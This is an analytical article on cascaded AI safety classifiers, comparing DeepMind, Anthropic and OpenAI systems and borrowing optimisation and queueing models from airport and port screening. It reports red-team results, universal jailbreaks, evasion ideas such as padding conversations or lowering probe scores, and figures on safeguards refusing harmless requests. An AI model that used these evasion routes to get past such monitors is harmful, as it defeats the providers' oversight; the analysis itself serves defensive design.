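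For a large provider, the upper threshold saves hardly any computing. In the running example, the first tier escalates 5% of traffic and the system flags 0.05%, so even if the first tier flagged that many exchanges by itself, the second tier's workload would fall by only 1%. But the upper threshold can catch harmful exchanges that the second tier would have let through. Suppose 40 of the 95 escalated harmful exchanges score above it. The system then catches all 40, plus 90% of the other 55, for a total of 89 or 90 instead of 85. If one harmless exchange in 10,000 also scores that high, though, the provider gets about 1,000 false flags a day on top of the existing 5,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the response to a flag. An immediate flag also avoids the wait for the second tier, which is useful when the model is partway through a harmful answer.

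### Finding the best pair of thresholds

Each pair of thresholds gives a cascade with its own cost and error rate, which the developer can plot as a point on a graph. Usually no pair matches the budget exactly. Kramár and colleagues fill the gaps between points by having the system pick one of two threshold pairs at random for each prompt, with fixed probabilities.

Suppose pair A defers 2% of prompts to the language model and has an error rate of 3.0%, while pair B defers 10% and has an error rate of 2.0%. If the system uses each with probability one half, it defers 6% of prompts on average and has an error rate of 2.5%. A third pair that defers 6% but has an error rate of 2.8% is therefore not worth using. By changing the probabilities, the system can reach any point on the straight line between A and B. The best achievable curve is the lower edge of the region covered by the lines between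 all such pairs, called the lower convex hull.

The developer can quickly find the lowest total error for each number of language model calls without trying every pair of thresholds. The developer sorts the validation prompts by probe score and starts with all of them deferred to the language model. Letting the probe clear the lowest-scoring prompt saves one call and changes the total error by the difference between the probe's error and the language model's error on that prompt. Letting the probe flag the highest-scoring prompt does the same at the other end. Choices at one end don't affect those at the other, so the developer can plot added error against calls saved separately for each end. Mixing randomly between thresholds replaces the bumps in both curves with straight lines, so each further call saved adds at least as much error as the one before. The developer can then trace the whole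 tradeoff curve by repeatedly taking the next saving from whichever end adds less error per call. Sorting is the slowest step, so the method stays fast even with many prompts.

The resulting curve is the best only among rules that use just the probe's score. A rule that also used other features of the prompt could do better, but it would need more training. Mixing pairs of thresholds is unnecessary if the developer only wants the lowest error, because the curve's lowest point is always at a corner, and each corner is a single pair. Kramár and colleagues also prefer a fixed pair for security, since an attacker who can retry may benefit from a rule that sometimes changes its answer.

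### How DeepMind's cascade performed

A cascade that backed a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The error rate is a weighted average over nine test sets, with false positives on ordinary prompts weighted most heavily. Flash alone scored 2.04% and the selected probe alone 2.64%. The improvement over Flash is doubtful because the error bars for most of the cascades and single checks overlap. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best operating points using the test results, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. Neither problem is large enough to explain the cost saving.

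The exact size of the saving is less clear. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts deferred at the best point as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same to check, a fiftieth of the cost would mean deferring 2% by the cost formula. But some test prompts were hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and a cascade that defers mostly short prompts will cost less than its deferral rate suggests. A provider should therefore calculate its saving in tokens rather than prompts.

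Deferring more prompts to the language model lowered the error rate up to a point, then raised it, because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong. Surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is larger and more expensive than Flash, gave worse results as a second tier at every level of cost, even though the estimate understated Pro's cost by ignoring the text it generates while reasoning.

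OpenAI found something similar with classifiers that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the version with 20 billion parameters had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% on two public moderation tests, and the version with 120 billion had 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI adds that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still beat these models, which may also be slow and expensive to run. A developer should therefore measure a second tier's accuracy on the exchanges that would reach it, rather than assume that a more expensive check is more accurate.

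### Averaging the two scores

In most cascades, the second tier ignores how suspicious the first one was. Anthropic's newest system uses both scores. For an escalated exchange it calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

using the raw scores, before the logistic function turns them into probabilities. If the probe gives +3 and the classifier −1, the final score is +1.2, on the harmful side of zero. If the probe gives +1 and the classifier −3, it is −0.8, so a confident classifier can overrule a lukewarm probe.

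Averaging the two checks' scores helps most when the checks make different errors. If both scores have random errors of the same size, with correlation ρ, the variance of the error in their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one score alone. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by only 5% when ρ is 0.9, but by 35% when ρ is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe's scores with those of two classifiers of different sizes on hired attackers' exchanges. The larger classifier's scores agreed more with the smaller classifier's than with the probe's. All three learned from the same pool of examples, so the training data probably doesn't explain this. A more likely reason is that only the probe uses the answering model's representation of the text. Unusual wording might confuse a small classifier even when the larger answering model has understood the request, and that model's activations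 would then reflect its understanding.

A weighted average of the probe and the larger classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat the average of the two classifiers, which takes more computation. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, but equal weights did almost as well. When they ran the classifier only on exchanges that the probe flagged, the combination still beat the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. On live traffic the reduction was smaller, about eighteenfold, because the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges.

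Averaging the probe's score with the second tier's has no effect on exchanges that the probe clears, and it makes the system depend on the probe twice. An attack that lowers the probe's score is less likely to reach the second tier, and if it does, the low score also pulls down the average. Whether attackers can exploit this depends on how hard the probe is to fool deliberately, which can't be measured with a fixed collection of old attacks. To test that, Anthropic paid people to attack the complete system.

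### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared their newest system, the fourth in the table below, with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The last column gives the range of true rates consistent with each count at the 95% level, assuming vulnerabilities are independent rare events.

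| System | Computing (first system = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two tiers, small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
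| Two tiers, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The computing figures fit the cost formula. Both two-tier systems use a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second tier. If running it on everything would take 64 units of computation on this scale, the third system should take 64 × (0.333 + 0.10), or 27.8, and the fourth 64 × 0.055, or 3.5. Both results match the reported figures. The cascade design therefore accounts for only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. The rest came from a newer model and more efficient software, for which Cunningham and colleagues give a factor of three (the figure of 64 implies slightly less).

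The refusal rates are less impressive than the paper's headline comparison of 0.05% with the earlier published system's 0.38%. Anthropic's later version of that older design refused only 0.073% of exchanges. The probe-based system also refused more than the two systems before it. At ten million exchanges a day, the difference between 0.036% and 0.050% is 1,400 more refusals daily. The systems guarded different models at different times, though, so part of the difference may come from what users were asking.

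The fourth system had only one vulnerability, which is very little evidence for Cunningham and colleagues' description of it as the most robust of the four. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the third system, it would still have one or none of the six vulnerabilities found in the two systems about half the time. If it were as vulnerable as the first system, which had 13 vulnerabilities, a result this good would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together provide somewhat better evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference this large from the first system would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Reading the prompt and response together therefore probably helped, but the data don't show whether the probe made the system safer or slightly less safe than its predecessor.

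These calculations also treat the queries as interchangeable, but a skilled attacker may send thousands of related queries while developing one idea. Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the two-tier systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions with their marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that work on all the questions. Better-informed and better-paid attackers should find more attacks that work, so the newer systems may be stronger than their rates suggest, but the new questions could have been harder or easier than the old ones.

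Attacks that worked on all eight questions are the most worrying. Attackers in the paid programme found four against the first system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours' work, and one against the second, which took 100 hours. They found none against the third, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme also found none against the fourth system in about 1,700 hours of attempts. That is good evidence that such attacks are hard to find, but weak evidence that none exist, because the programme missed the attacks that outside experts found on the third system.

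Cunningham and colleagues found some of the weaknesses in the software around the classifiers, where bugs could let harmful exchanges through however good the classifiers were. A cascade adds another place for such bugs. If the first tier flags an exchange but the software fails to pass it on, the exchange misses the second check just as if the first tier had cleared it. Testing each tier separately would not reveal this fault.

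### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's first tier flags conversations about biology, and its second, a reasoning model, classifies which category of biological threat a response belongs to, if any. The GPT-5 system card reports 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision for the first tier. These scores measure how well it detects biology, and nearly all conversations about biology are harmless. If the test conversations were typical of real traffic, the first tier would escalate about 1.3 conversations (0.960 ÷ 0.737) for every one that is about biology. A provider with 2% biology in its traffic would then escalate about 2.6% of all conversations.

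Multiplying the two tiers' recall figures gives the system's overall recall only if both describe the same harmful exchanges. The first tier's 96.0% is its recall on biology conversations in general. A request for help with a weapon might be easier than average to recognise as biology, or harder if the user has disguised it. The second tier's 83.8% comes from a difficult test set that included attacks an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research, so its recall on the harmful conversations that the first tier escalates could be much higher. The system also checks each conversation at several points, and a harmful one may have to get past it more than once. The share of harmful conversations the system catches could well be above the 80% that multiplication gives, but it could be lower if attackers concentrate on the topic classifier.

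According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026), the first tier now combines the older kind of topic classifier with newer ones that read the model's activations, for both biology and cybersecurity. It escalates a conversation if any classifier flags it. This rule raises both recall and false positives, whereas a second tier lowers both. Two classifiers that each catch 90% of harmful exchanges and escalate 3% of traffic would together catch 99% and escalate 5.9% if their errors were independent. If they always agreed, the second would add nothing. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has activation classifiers monitor the answer as the model writes it. When one flags the answer, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

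OpenAI reports that the second tier performs about as well for Astra as it did for GPT-5.5, an earlier model whose safeguards had a mixed record in outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours of expert work to find an attack on GPT-5.5 that succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

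The cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can get in the way of harmless users. The increase doesn't mean that recall rose tenfold, because "potentially harmful" covers a lot of legitimate security work.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, sent biology requests to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. These figures include refusals by the models themselves and answers that gave no substance, so they describe all the defences together. A refusal multiplies the odds that a request was harmful by about 66 for Sol (66.2 / 1) and 18 for Astra (82.9 / 4.7).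 Astra therefore stopped more of the dangerous requests, but each of its refusals was weaker evidence against the person who had asked.

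## How airports and ports allocate scarce inspection capacity

A provider that sets its threshold by recall must then find enough second-tier capacity for whatever the first tier escalates. Airports and ports, by contrast, usually start with a fixed number of machines and officers and must decide which travellers or containers get the thorough inspection. Operations researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. They define a quantity to maximise and a set of limits, then look for the best plan within those limits.

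### Sorting travellers into screening classes

The system that US airports introduced in 1998 had only two levels of screening, one for the travellers it picked out, called selectees, and one for everybody else. McLay, Jacobson and Kobza (2006), in *A multilevel passenger screening problem for aviation security*, allow any number of levels. They call each level a class, meaning a set of devices and procedures that a traveller goes through, and a budget limits how many travellers can go into the better classes. McLay (2004), in *Passenger Prescreening Issues in Aviation Security*, also sets out a version in which the limit is the capacity of the machines. It has three ingredients:

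- A prescreening system gives each traveller a risk score between 0 and 1.
- Class i detects a share Lᵢ of the threats that pass through it.
- Each type of device can handle a certain number of travellers in the period, and all the classes that use it share that number.

The planner puts every traveller in exactly one class, stays within the capacities, and maximises

total security = Σ Lᵢ × Rᵢ, where Rᵢ = sum of the risk scores in class i ÷ sum of all risk scores

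If one traveller is a threat, Rᵢ is the probability that this traveller is in class i. Total security is therefore the probability that the system detects a threat when there is one. Doubling every score would not change these probabilities, so the scores only need to be right relative to each other.

McLay's example has three classes. The lightest consists of an explosives scan for checked bags, an X-ray for hand luggage and a metal detector for the traveller. She assumes that these checks miss 12%, 20% and 30% of threats respectively, and that a threat is equally likely to be in checked bags, in hand luggage or on the traveller, which gives a detection rate of 79.3%. The second class adds a hand-held metal detector and a search of the hand luggage, which raises the rate to 92.7%. The third also includes a test of opened bags for traces of explosives, which raises it to 96.4%. The third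 class improves detection much less than the second does, which may be why two classes are often enough. INFORMS reports that an analysis of the budget version found two classes particularly effective, and that with more classes the best plan is more sensitive to changes in passenger numbers and machine capacity.

With two classes, the best plan is to sort travellers by risk score and fill the thorough class with the highest scorers first. If a low-risk traveller had a place there and a high-risk one did not, swapping them would raise total security without using more capacity. The same argument works for more classes, so the planner only has to decide how many travellers go into each. That can still be difficult when many classes share devices. McLay reports that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

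She applied the model to 3,664 passengers on 71 flights in an airline's busiest half hour. In one version, 80% of passengers have a risk score of 0.1, 19.5% have 0.3 and 0.5% have 0.9. By these figures, the riskiest fifth of passengers hold 44% of the total risk. If the second class has room for a fifth of passengers, choosing the riskiest gives a total security of 85.2%, while choosing at random gives 82.0%. In general, with two classes,

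gain over random choice = (L₂ − L₁) × (share of risk in the thorough class − share of travellers in it)

Here the gain is 0.134 × (0.44 − 0.20), or about 3 percentage points. It is small because the light check is already fairly good and the 80% of passengers with the lowest scores account for more than half of the risk. Prescreening helps much more when the thorough check is far better than the light one and the risk is concentrated in a few people.

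McLay also tried scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. These gave lower security than the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 scores when equipment was scarce, and higher security when it was plentiful, because the risk is distributed differently. The riskiest 5% of passengers account for 10% of the risk with evenly spread scores and 13% with the other set, while the riskiest half account for 75% and 65%. The two cases are equal at a capacity of about 30%. If a system escalates only 5% of queries, its security depends on how well the scores pick out the very riskiest ones.

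### Travellers who arrive one at a time

So far the planner has known every score before assigning anyone. At a real checkpoint, an officer must assign each traveller to a class before seeing the next. McLay, Jacobson and Nikolaev (2009) model this in *A sequential stochastic passenger screening problem for aviation security*, with two classes and a limited number of places in the thorough one. They treat it as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the best choice depends only on the current situation. Here, the situation consists of the number of travellers still to come, the number of places left, and the current traveller's score.

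Dynamic programming solves such a problem by working backwards from the last traveller. Let V(n, k) be the total risk that the best policy can expect to put in the thorough class when n travellers are still to come and k places remain. Suppose the traveller at the desk has score a, and n more will follow. Giving this traveller a place leads to an expected total of a + V(n, k − 1), and refusing leads to V(n, k). The officer should therefore give the place if

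a ≥ V(n, k) − V(n, k − 1)

The right-hand side is what the place would be worth to later travellers. It doesn't depend on a, so the best policy is a risk threshold, and the threshold moves as places fill and the day goes on. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes these values:

| Travellers still to come | 1 place left | 2 places left | 3 places left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
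| 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With one place left and one traveller to come, the threshold is that traveller's average score, 0.5. With two to come, the officer could give the place to the first if that traveller scores above 0.5, and otherwise keep it for the second. Half the time the first traveller gets the place, with an average score of 0.75, and half the time the second does, with an average of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.625. An officer who uses too many places early has fewer left and faces a higher threshold.

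When there are several classes, several thresholds divide the range of scores into bands. *Risk-Based Policies for Airport Security Checkpoint Screening* (McLay, Lee and Jacobson, 2010) adapts a general result about assigning tasks that arrive in sequence, and gives a condition under which the resulting rule is exactly optimal. *A Sequential Stochastic Security System Design Problem for Aviation Security* adds an earlier stage in which the airport chooses which devices to buy within its budget and space. *Optimal aviation security screening strategies with dynamic passenger risk updates* (2012) covers travellers whose scores change between screening stages. That version is the closest to an AI cascade, where the first tier's result is new evidence about the exchange.

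INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says the models directly affected TSA PreCheck, which gives lighter screening to travellers who have passed a background check. However, INFORMS has an interest in promoting the field, and influence on PreCheck's design would not show that the programme detects more threats.

A large AI provider has less need for a threshold that reacts to each arrival. At ten million exchanges a day, or about 417,000 an hour, a fixed threshold that 5% of exchanges exceed would flag about 20,800 an hour. If exchanges were independent and the mix of traffic stayed the same, that number would typically vary by about 140 from hour to hour, or less than 1%. Changes in the mix are a much bigger problem, as Tehabsim and colleagues found when they ran their probes on real conversations. Jacobson instead sets thresholds from the distribution of scores. If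 the thorough class can take 20% of travellers, the threshold is the score that 80% of them fall below. A provider could do the same with its latest traffic. This keeps the second tier's workload steady, but recall can fall without warning when harmless exchanges start to score higher.

### Which test to run next on a container

Ports can check a container in several ways, such as measuring its radiation, taking X-ray or gamma-ray images and opening it by hand, and the result of one check can determine which comes next. A decision tree describes the possible sequences of checks. Each branching point is a sensor, the branches are its possible readings, and every path ends with inspectors either releasing the container or opening it. A two-tier cascade for screening AI queries is a very small decision tree, with at most two checks per query.

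In 2003 Phillip Stroud and Kevin Saeger, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, looked for the cheapest decision tree by examining every reasonable one. They treated each sensor's reading as either high or low, and kept only rules that depended on all the sensors and in which a more suspicious reading never made a container look safer. *Experimental Analysis of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms for Port of Entry Inspection* (Anand, Madigan and colleagues, 2006) gives the number of remaining trees as 4 for two sensors, 60 for three, 11,808 for four and 263,515,920 for five. Examining them all is practical for four sensors but not for five.

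*Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies* (Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues, 2006) describes Stroud and Saeger's test case. Its four sensors cost $0.32, $0.92, $57 and $176 per container, opening a container costs $600, and the plan has to catch 81.5% of dangerous containers. The best decision trees open a container if sensors 1 and 4 both read high, or if sensors 2 and 3 and at least one other read high. They cost $13.56 per container. Every container goes through the two cheap sensors, 14% go through the third and 2% go through the fourth.

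The order of the sensors greatly affects the cost. Of the 148 trees that apply this same rule, the worst 14 cost more than $148 per container because they begin with one of the expensive sensors. Even in the best trees, the $57 sensor accounts for about $8 of the $13.56 cost per container. A provider with several checks at different prices should therefore look closely at how many exchanges reach the middle ones.

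Boros and colleagues divide each sensor's readings into several ranges and follow the containers through the tests, which avoids examining decision trees one by one. A container's history is the list of tests it has had, the range of each reading, and the final decision, for example "sensor 2 high, sensor 1 low, sensor 3 medium, release". The unknowns are the shares of containers that follow each history. Inspectors choose the next sensor but not its reading, and this gives the main constraint. If 40% of harmless containers fall in a sensor's middle range, then 40% of the harmless containers sent to that sensor must continue from that range.

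Detection, cost and the load on each sensor are all weighted sums of these shares. The problem is therefore a linear programme, which maximises one weighted sum while keeping others within limits, and standard software can solve very large ones. With seven ranges for each of four sensors, there are well over 10⁵⁰ possible trees, but the linear programme has only 132,945 variables. Boros and colleagues solved it in about 41 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

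At the same detection rate of 81.5%, the cost fell to $12.07, 11% below that of Stroud and Saeger's best tree. Most of the improvement seems to come from keeping more detail about each reading. When each sensor's readings were split into only two ranges, without tuning the dividing point, the linear programme's best plan cost $16.75, and the cost fell as the number of ranges rose. Query screening should benefit in the same way if the first tier passes on its actual score, as it does in Anthropic's newest system.

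The linear programme can also mix trees, randomly sending some containers through one tree and the rest through another. (DeepMind's cascade can mix pairs of thresholds in the same way.) Mixing helps most when money is short. Boros and colleagues give an example with one sensor, where a scan costs 1 unit, opening a container costs 5, and the budget is 1 unit per container. Scanning every container uses the entire budget, so inspectors open none and catch nothing. Opening a random fifth of containers catches 20% of the dangerous ones. The best plan is to scan a random 70% and open the most suspicious 9% of those, which catches about 33% by their figures for the sensor.

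Boros and colleagues assumed that the sensors' readings are independent for containers of the same type, because they had no data on how the readings are related. The method requires only the shares of harmless and dangerous containers that would follow each history. An AI provider could estimate those shares by running all its checks on a labelled collection of exchanges, which a port can hardly do with smuggled bombs. But four checks with seven ranges each have 2,401 combinations of readings. A few thousand harmful examples would average about one per combination, so the provider would have to use fewer ranges or accept very rough estimates.

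Anand and colleagues tested how far the best tree depends on guesses about the danger by varying the damage from a missed bomb between $25 million and $500 billion, the cost of a false alarm between $180 and $720, and the probability of a bomb between 3 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. With four sensors, only five of the 11,808 trees came first in more than 1% of the trials in any experiment. They call the result remarkably stable, but this is partly because they drew values evenly from these very wide ranges, so a missed bomb nearly always had a far higher expected cost than in Stroud and Saeger's own case. When they fixed the probability of a bomb at Stroud and Saeger's value, 3 in 100 million, different trees came first. When they varied the sensors' thresholds, 244 trees came first at least once. The best order of checks therefore depends a good deal on how accurate the checks are, which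 a provider can measure more easily than the damage from a missed query.

### A ceiling set by the first layers

The tree models assume that officials have already chosen which containers to inspect. Boros and colleagues expected ports to use their method only on the 5–10% of containers selected this way. Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, include that choice in their model, where it matters more than any later step.

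Their model has eleven layers. The first three are a shipper certification scheme, the seal on the container, and software that labels containers as trusted or untrusted from their paperwork. The other eight are four tests, each used at both the foreign port and the US port: a neutron detector, a gamma-ray detector, gamma-ray imaging, and opening the container. The government chooses which containers to test, how strictly, and with how many machines and staff, within a budget and limits on delay. The terrorists then choose the shipper, the size of the container, and the amount of shielding that give them the best chance of avoiding detection. The government looks for the plan with the highest detection rate against the terrorists' best response.

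The software labelled about 3% of containers untrusted, and US policy at the time was, roughly, to test only those. Wein and colleagues found that no such policy could detect more than 9.75% of weapons sent through an uncertified shipper, or 24% through a certified one, however much the government spent on testing. To calculate these limits, they assumed that the seal reveals tampering 5% of the time and that the software flags an uncertified shipper's container 5% of the time if it holds a weapon, so a weapon gets past both with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. For a certified shipper, they assumed that certification stops the attempt 20% of the time and the software never flags the container, so a weapon gets past certification and the seal with probability 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.

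These results all depend on the assumption that the software catches 5% of weapons, a figure Wein and colleagues chose by judgment and believed to be generous. That is barely better than chance, since picking 3% of containers at random would find 3% of weapons. If the software caught half of weapons, the ceiling on detection for an uncertified shipper would be 52.5%. The first tier of an AI cascade also limits how much the cascade can catch, but even the simple probes that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught, on average, far more than 5% of published jailbreaks.

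To detect at least 90% of weapons, the government would also have to test trusted containers and open any that imaging could not penetrate. Wein and colleagues put the cost at about $2 billion a year at US ports or $11 billion at foreign ones. Radiation detectors account for only 2–10% of this, and opening containers costs about 70% more than imaging them. In their model, improving the middle check by adding high-energy X-ray machines, which penetrate denser cargo, roughly halved the total cost because inspectors had to open far fewer containers. The high detection rates are probably optimistic because the model counts a weapon as found whenever imaging could physically show its shielding. When an ABC News team shipped depleted uranium in a lead-lined pipe, the pipe was visible in the image but the analyst missed it.

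Improving an early layer can cost even less. A hypothetical $100 electronic seal that revealed 95% of tampering would raise detection to at least 95% for about $200 million a year, with no testing at either port. Wein and colleagues warn that sophisticated terrorists would probably learn to defeat such seals.

Ports can also plan the first and second inspections together. *An integrated model for screening cargo containers* (2013) does this with a linear programme, given a budget and each container's risk label.

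### The same calculation for queries

Suppose an AI provider's second tier can take 5% of traffic and catches 90% of the harm it sees. In this example the first tier can also flag exchanges by itself, as in DeepMind's cascade with two thresholds, and it catches 50% of the harm that the second tier never sees. Before either check runs, the provider sorts exchanges into three risk classes, perhaps by topic and by the account's history:

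| Risk class | Share of traffic | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 60% |
| Medium | 9% | 30% |
| Low | 90% | 10% |

The provider fills the second tier from the top. All of the high class goes in, which takes 1% of traffic. The remaining 4% goes to the medium class and covers four-ninths of it. The second tier therefore sees 60% + (4/9 × 30%), or 73.3% of the harm. The share of harm caught is

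0.90 × 73.3% + 0.50 × 26.7% = 79.3%

If the provider chose the 5% at random, the second tier would screen 5% of the harm and the system would catch 0.90 × 5% + 0.50 × 95%, or 52%. Choosing by risk adds about 27 percentage points, nine times as much as in McLay's airport example. The gain is larger here because the second tier is much better than the first and the harm is much more concentrated.

One more point of capacity would cover another ninth of the medium class, which holds 3.3% of the harm. Moving that from a 50% check to a 90% check catches 0.4 × 3.3%, or about 1.3 percentage points more. Economists call this the shadow price of capacity. A linear programme like that of Boros and colleagues produces one for every limit it contains, so a planner can see at once which limit is most worth relaxing. In this example the shadow price changes abruptly each time a class is full:

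| Second-tier capacity | Harm caught, riskiest first | Harm caught, random choice | Value of one more point, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 24 points |
| 1% | 74% | 50.4% | 1.3 points |
| 5% | 79.3% | 52% | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 86% | 54% | 0.04 points |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | none |

At ten million exchanges a day, one percentage point of capacity is 100,000 checks. If 100 exchanges a day are harmful, catching one more of them takes about 4,200 checks in the high class, 75,000 in the medium class and 2.25 million in the low class. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per check, that is about $4, $75 and $2,250, before counting the cost of false flags. A provider that worries about weapons should be willing to pay all three prices, but it should check all of the medium class before spending money on the low class.

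By the same arithmetic, at 5% capacity, raising the second tier's recall from 90% to 95% adds 3.7 points, and raising the first tier's from 50% to 60% adds 2.7. Either might be easier than increasing capacity to 6%, which requires buying 20% more hardware.

Exchanges also differ from travellers in how much capacity they use, because checking a very long conversation takes far more computing than checking a single question. The provider should therefore rank exchanges by risk per unit of computing, which is the standard approach to the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. This ranking would put very long conversations near the bottom unless their risk was high enough to make up for their length, so an attacker could pad a conversation to make a check less likely.

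### Where the assumptions break down

All these figures depend on the provider knowing how much harm each class holds. Suppose half of the harm expected in the high class is really in the low one, so that the true shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The same allocation then catches 67% of the harm instead of 79%. That 12-point loss is larger than the 7 points the provider would lose if the second tier's recall fell from 90% to 80%. INFORMS describes a similar finding that, when only a small share of airport passengers are selectees, the accuracy of prescreening does more to prevent attacks than the quality of the devices that screen the selectees' bags. The record on whether real risk scores are accurate enough is mixed.

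The provider would tend to miss such an error in its own results, because it finds more harm where it looks harder. In the original example, the system catches 54 of the 60 harmful exchanges in the high class, about 20 of the 30 in the medium class, and 5 of the 10 in the low class. Judging by its flags alone, the provider would conclude that the high class holds 68% of the harm and the low class only 6%. If it then moved more capacity to the high class, the next results would be skewed even further towards that class.

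The airport models also assume that nothing the airport does will change a traveller's risk score. If every attacker could move to the low class, the provider's 79% would fall to 50%, slightly worse than the 52% from random choice. Wein and colleagues avoid this mistake by assuming that terrorists will respond to the government's plan. They therefore recommend testing a random 20–40% of trusted containers as well as the untrusted ones, guessing that a detection rate in that range may be enough to deter an attack.

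McLay's results also depend on the devices missing threats independently. She multiplies their miss rates, so a metal detector that misses 30% and a hand-held one that misses 20% together miss 6%. If the metal detector also misses everything the hand-held one misses, such as a ceramic knife, the two together still miss 20%. Assuming the same overlap between the X-ray and the hand search cuts her second class's detection rate from 92.7% to 82.7%, and its advantage over the lightest class from 13 points to 3. With an advantage that small, it would hardly matter whom the airport put in the second class.

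Finally, total security adds up travellers one by one, which is wrong when inspecting one case helps only if related cases are inspected too. McLay gives an example with checked bags. Three flights carry 100, 40 and 20 passengers and have 5, 2 and 1 selectee bags, and the airport can screen five bags. A flight is safe from an attack using a checked bag only if the airport screens all of its selectee bags. Screening the bags on the two smaller flights leaves one flight and 100 passengers exposed, while screening those on the largest leaves two flights and 60 passengers exposed. If the airport only counted the bags it screened, any five would be equally good, even if one bag went unscreened on every flight.

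The same problem arises when a user spreads a harmful project over many exchanges. If an account has five suspicious exchanges and a check must read all of them to recognise the project, reading only three uses capacity and catches nothing. In that case, the provider should assign second-tier capacity to whole accounts or conversations, ranked by total risk divided by the computing needed to read them in full.

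## What happens when the expensive check has a queue

Allocation models like McLay's treat capacity as a number of checks per period, but each user has to wait for their own check. If the second tier is busy, an exchange sent there has to queue, and the wait can be much longer than the check itself. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that wait from a few quantities a provider can measure.

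### Why waits grow steeply

The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of exchanges that reach the second tier per second. The checking time runs from the moment a check starts, so it excludes the wait. A server is anything that handles one check at a time, and utilisation is the share of the servers' time that checks take up:

utilisation ρ = λ × mean checking time ÷ number of servers

If utilisation is above 100%, work arrives faster than the servers can finish it, and the queue keeps growing. Queues also form well below 100%, because arrivals cluster by chance and a server can't save its idle time for later. At 50% utilisation the servers usually clear one cluster before the next arrives, but at 95% they often don't, so the queue builds up.

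Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, treat a language model as a single server with a queue. They use a standard result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which for a screening tier becomes

mean wait = λ × mean of (checking time)² ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

The same formula is easier to interpret in this form:

mean wait = mean checking time × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2

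Here v is the standard deviation of the checking times divided by their mean. If every check takes equally long, v is 0. If checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones, v is 1 and the last factor equals 1. The mean wait is then one mean checking time at 50% utilisation, four at 80%, nine at 90% and ninety-nine at 99%.

Checking times vary because exchanges differ so much in length, and this variation makes the mean wait longer. Suppose 90% of checks take half a second and 10% take 10.5 seconds. The mean is 1.5 seconds, but v² is 4, so the mean wait is five times what it would be if every check took exactly 1.5 seconds. The server spends 70% of its busy time on the long checks, and everything that arrives during one has to wait.

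A time limit on checks can therefore shorten waits a lot. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, found that limiting the output of a very small fraction of requests can greatly reduce queueing delay. With the checking times above and one server at 80% utilisation, the mean wait is 15 seconds. Cutting off the long checks after 5.5 seconds reduces it to 1.9 seconds. But the provider then needs a rule for exchanges whose checks didn't finish, and letting them through would reward attackers for making exchanges slow to judge.

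A provider can also have the second tier reason less before each verdict. Ozbas and Bastopcu assume that more reasoning improves accuracy with diminishing returns, while checking time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. They prove that exactly one allocation of tokens gives the best balance between accuracy and delay. Extra reasoning on one query delays every query behind it, so their formula implies that a busier server should reason less.

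### Ten servers for 500,000 escalations

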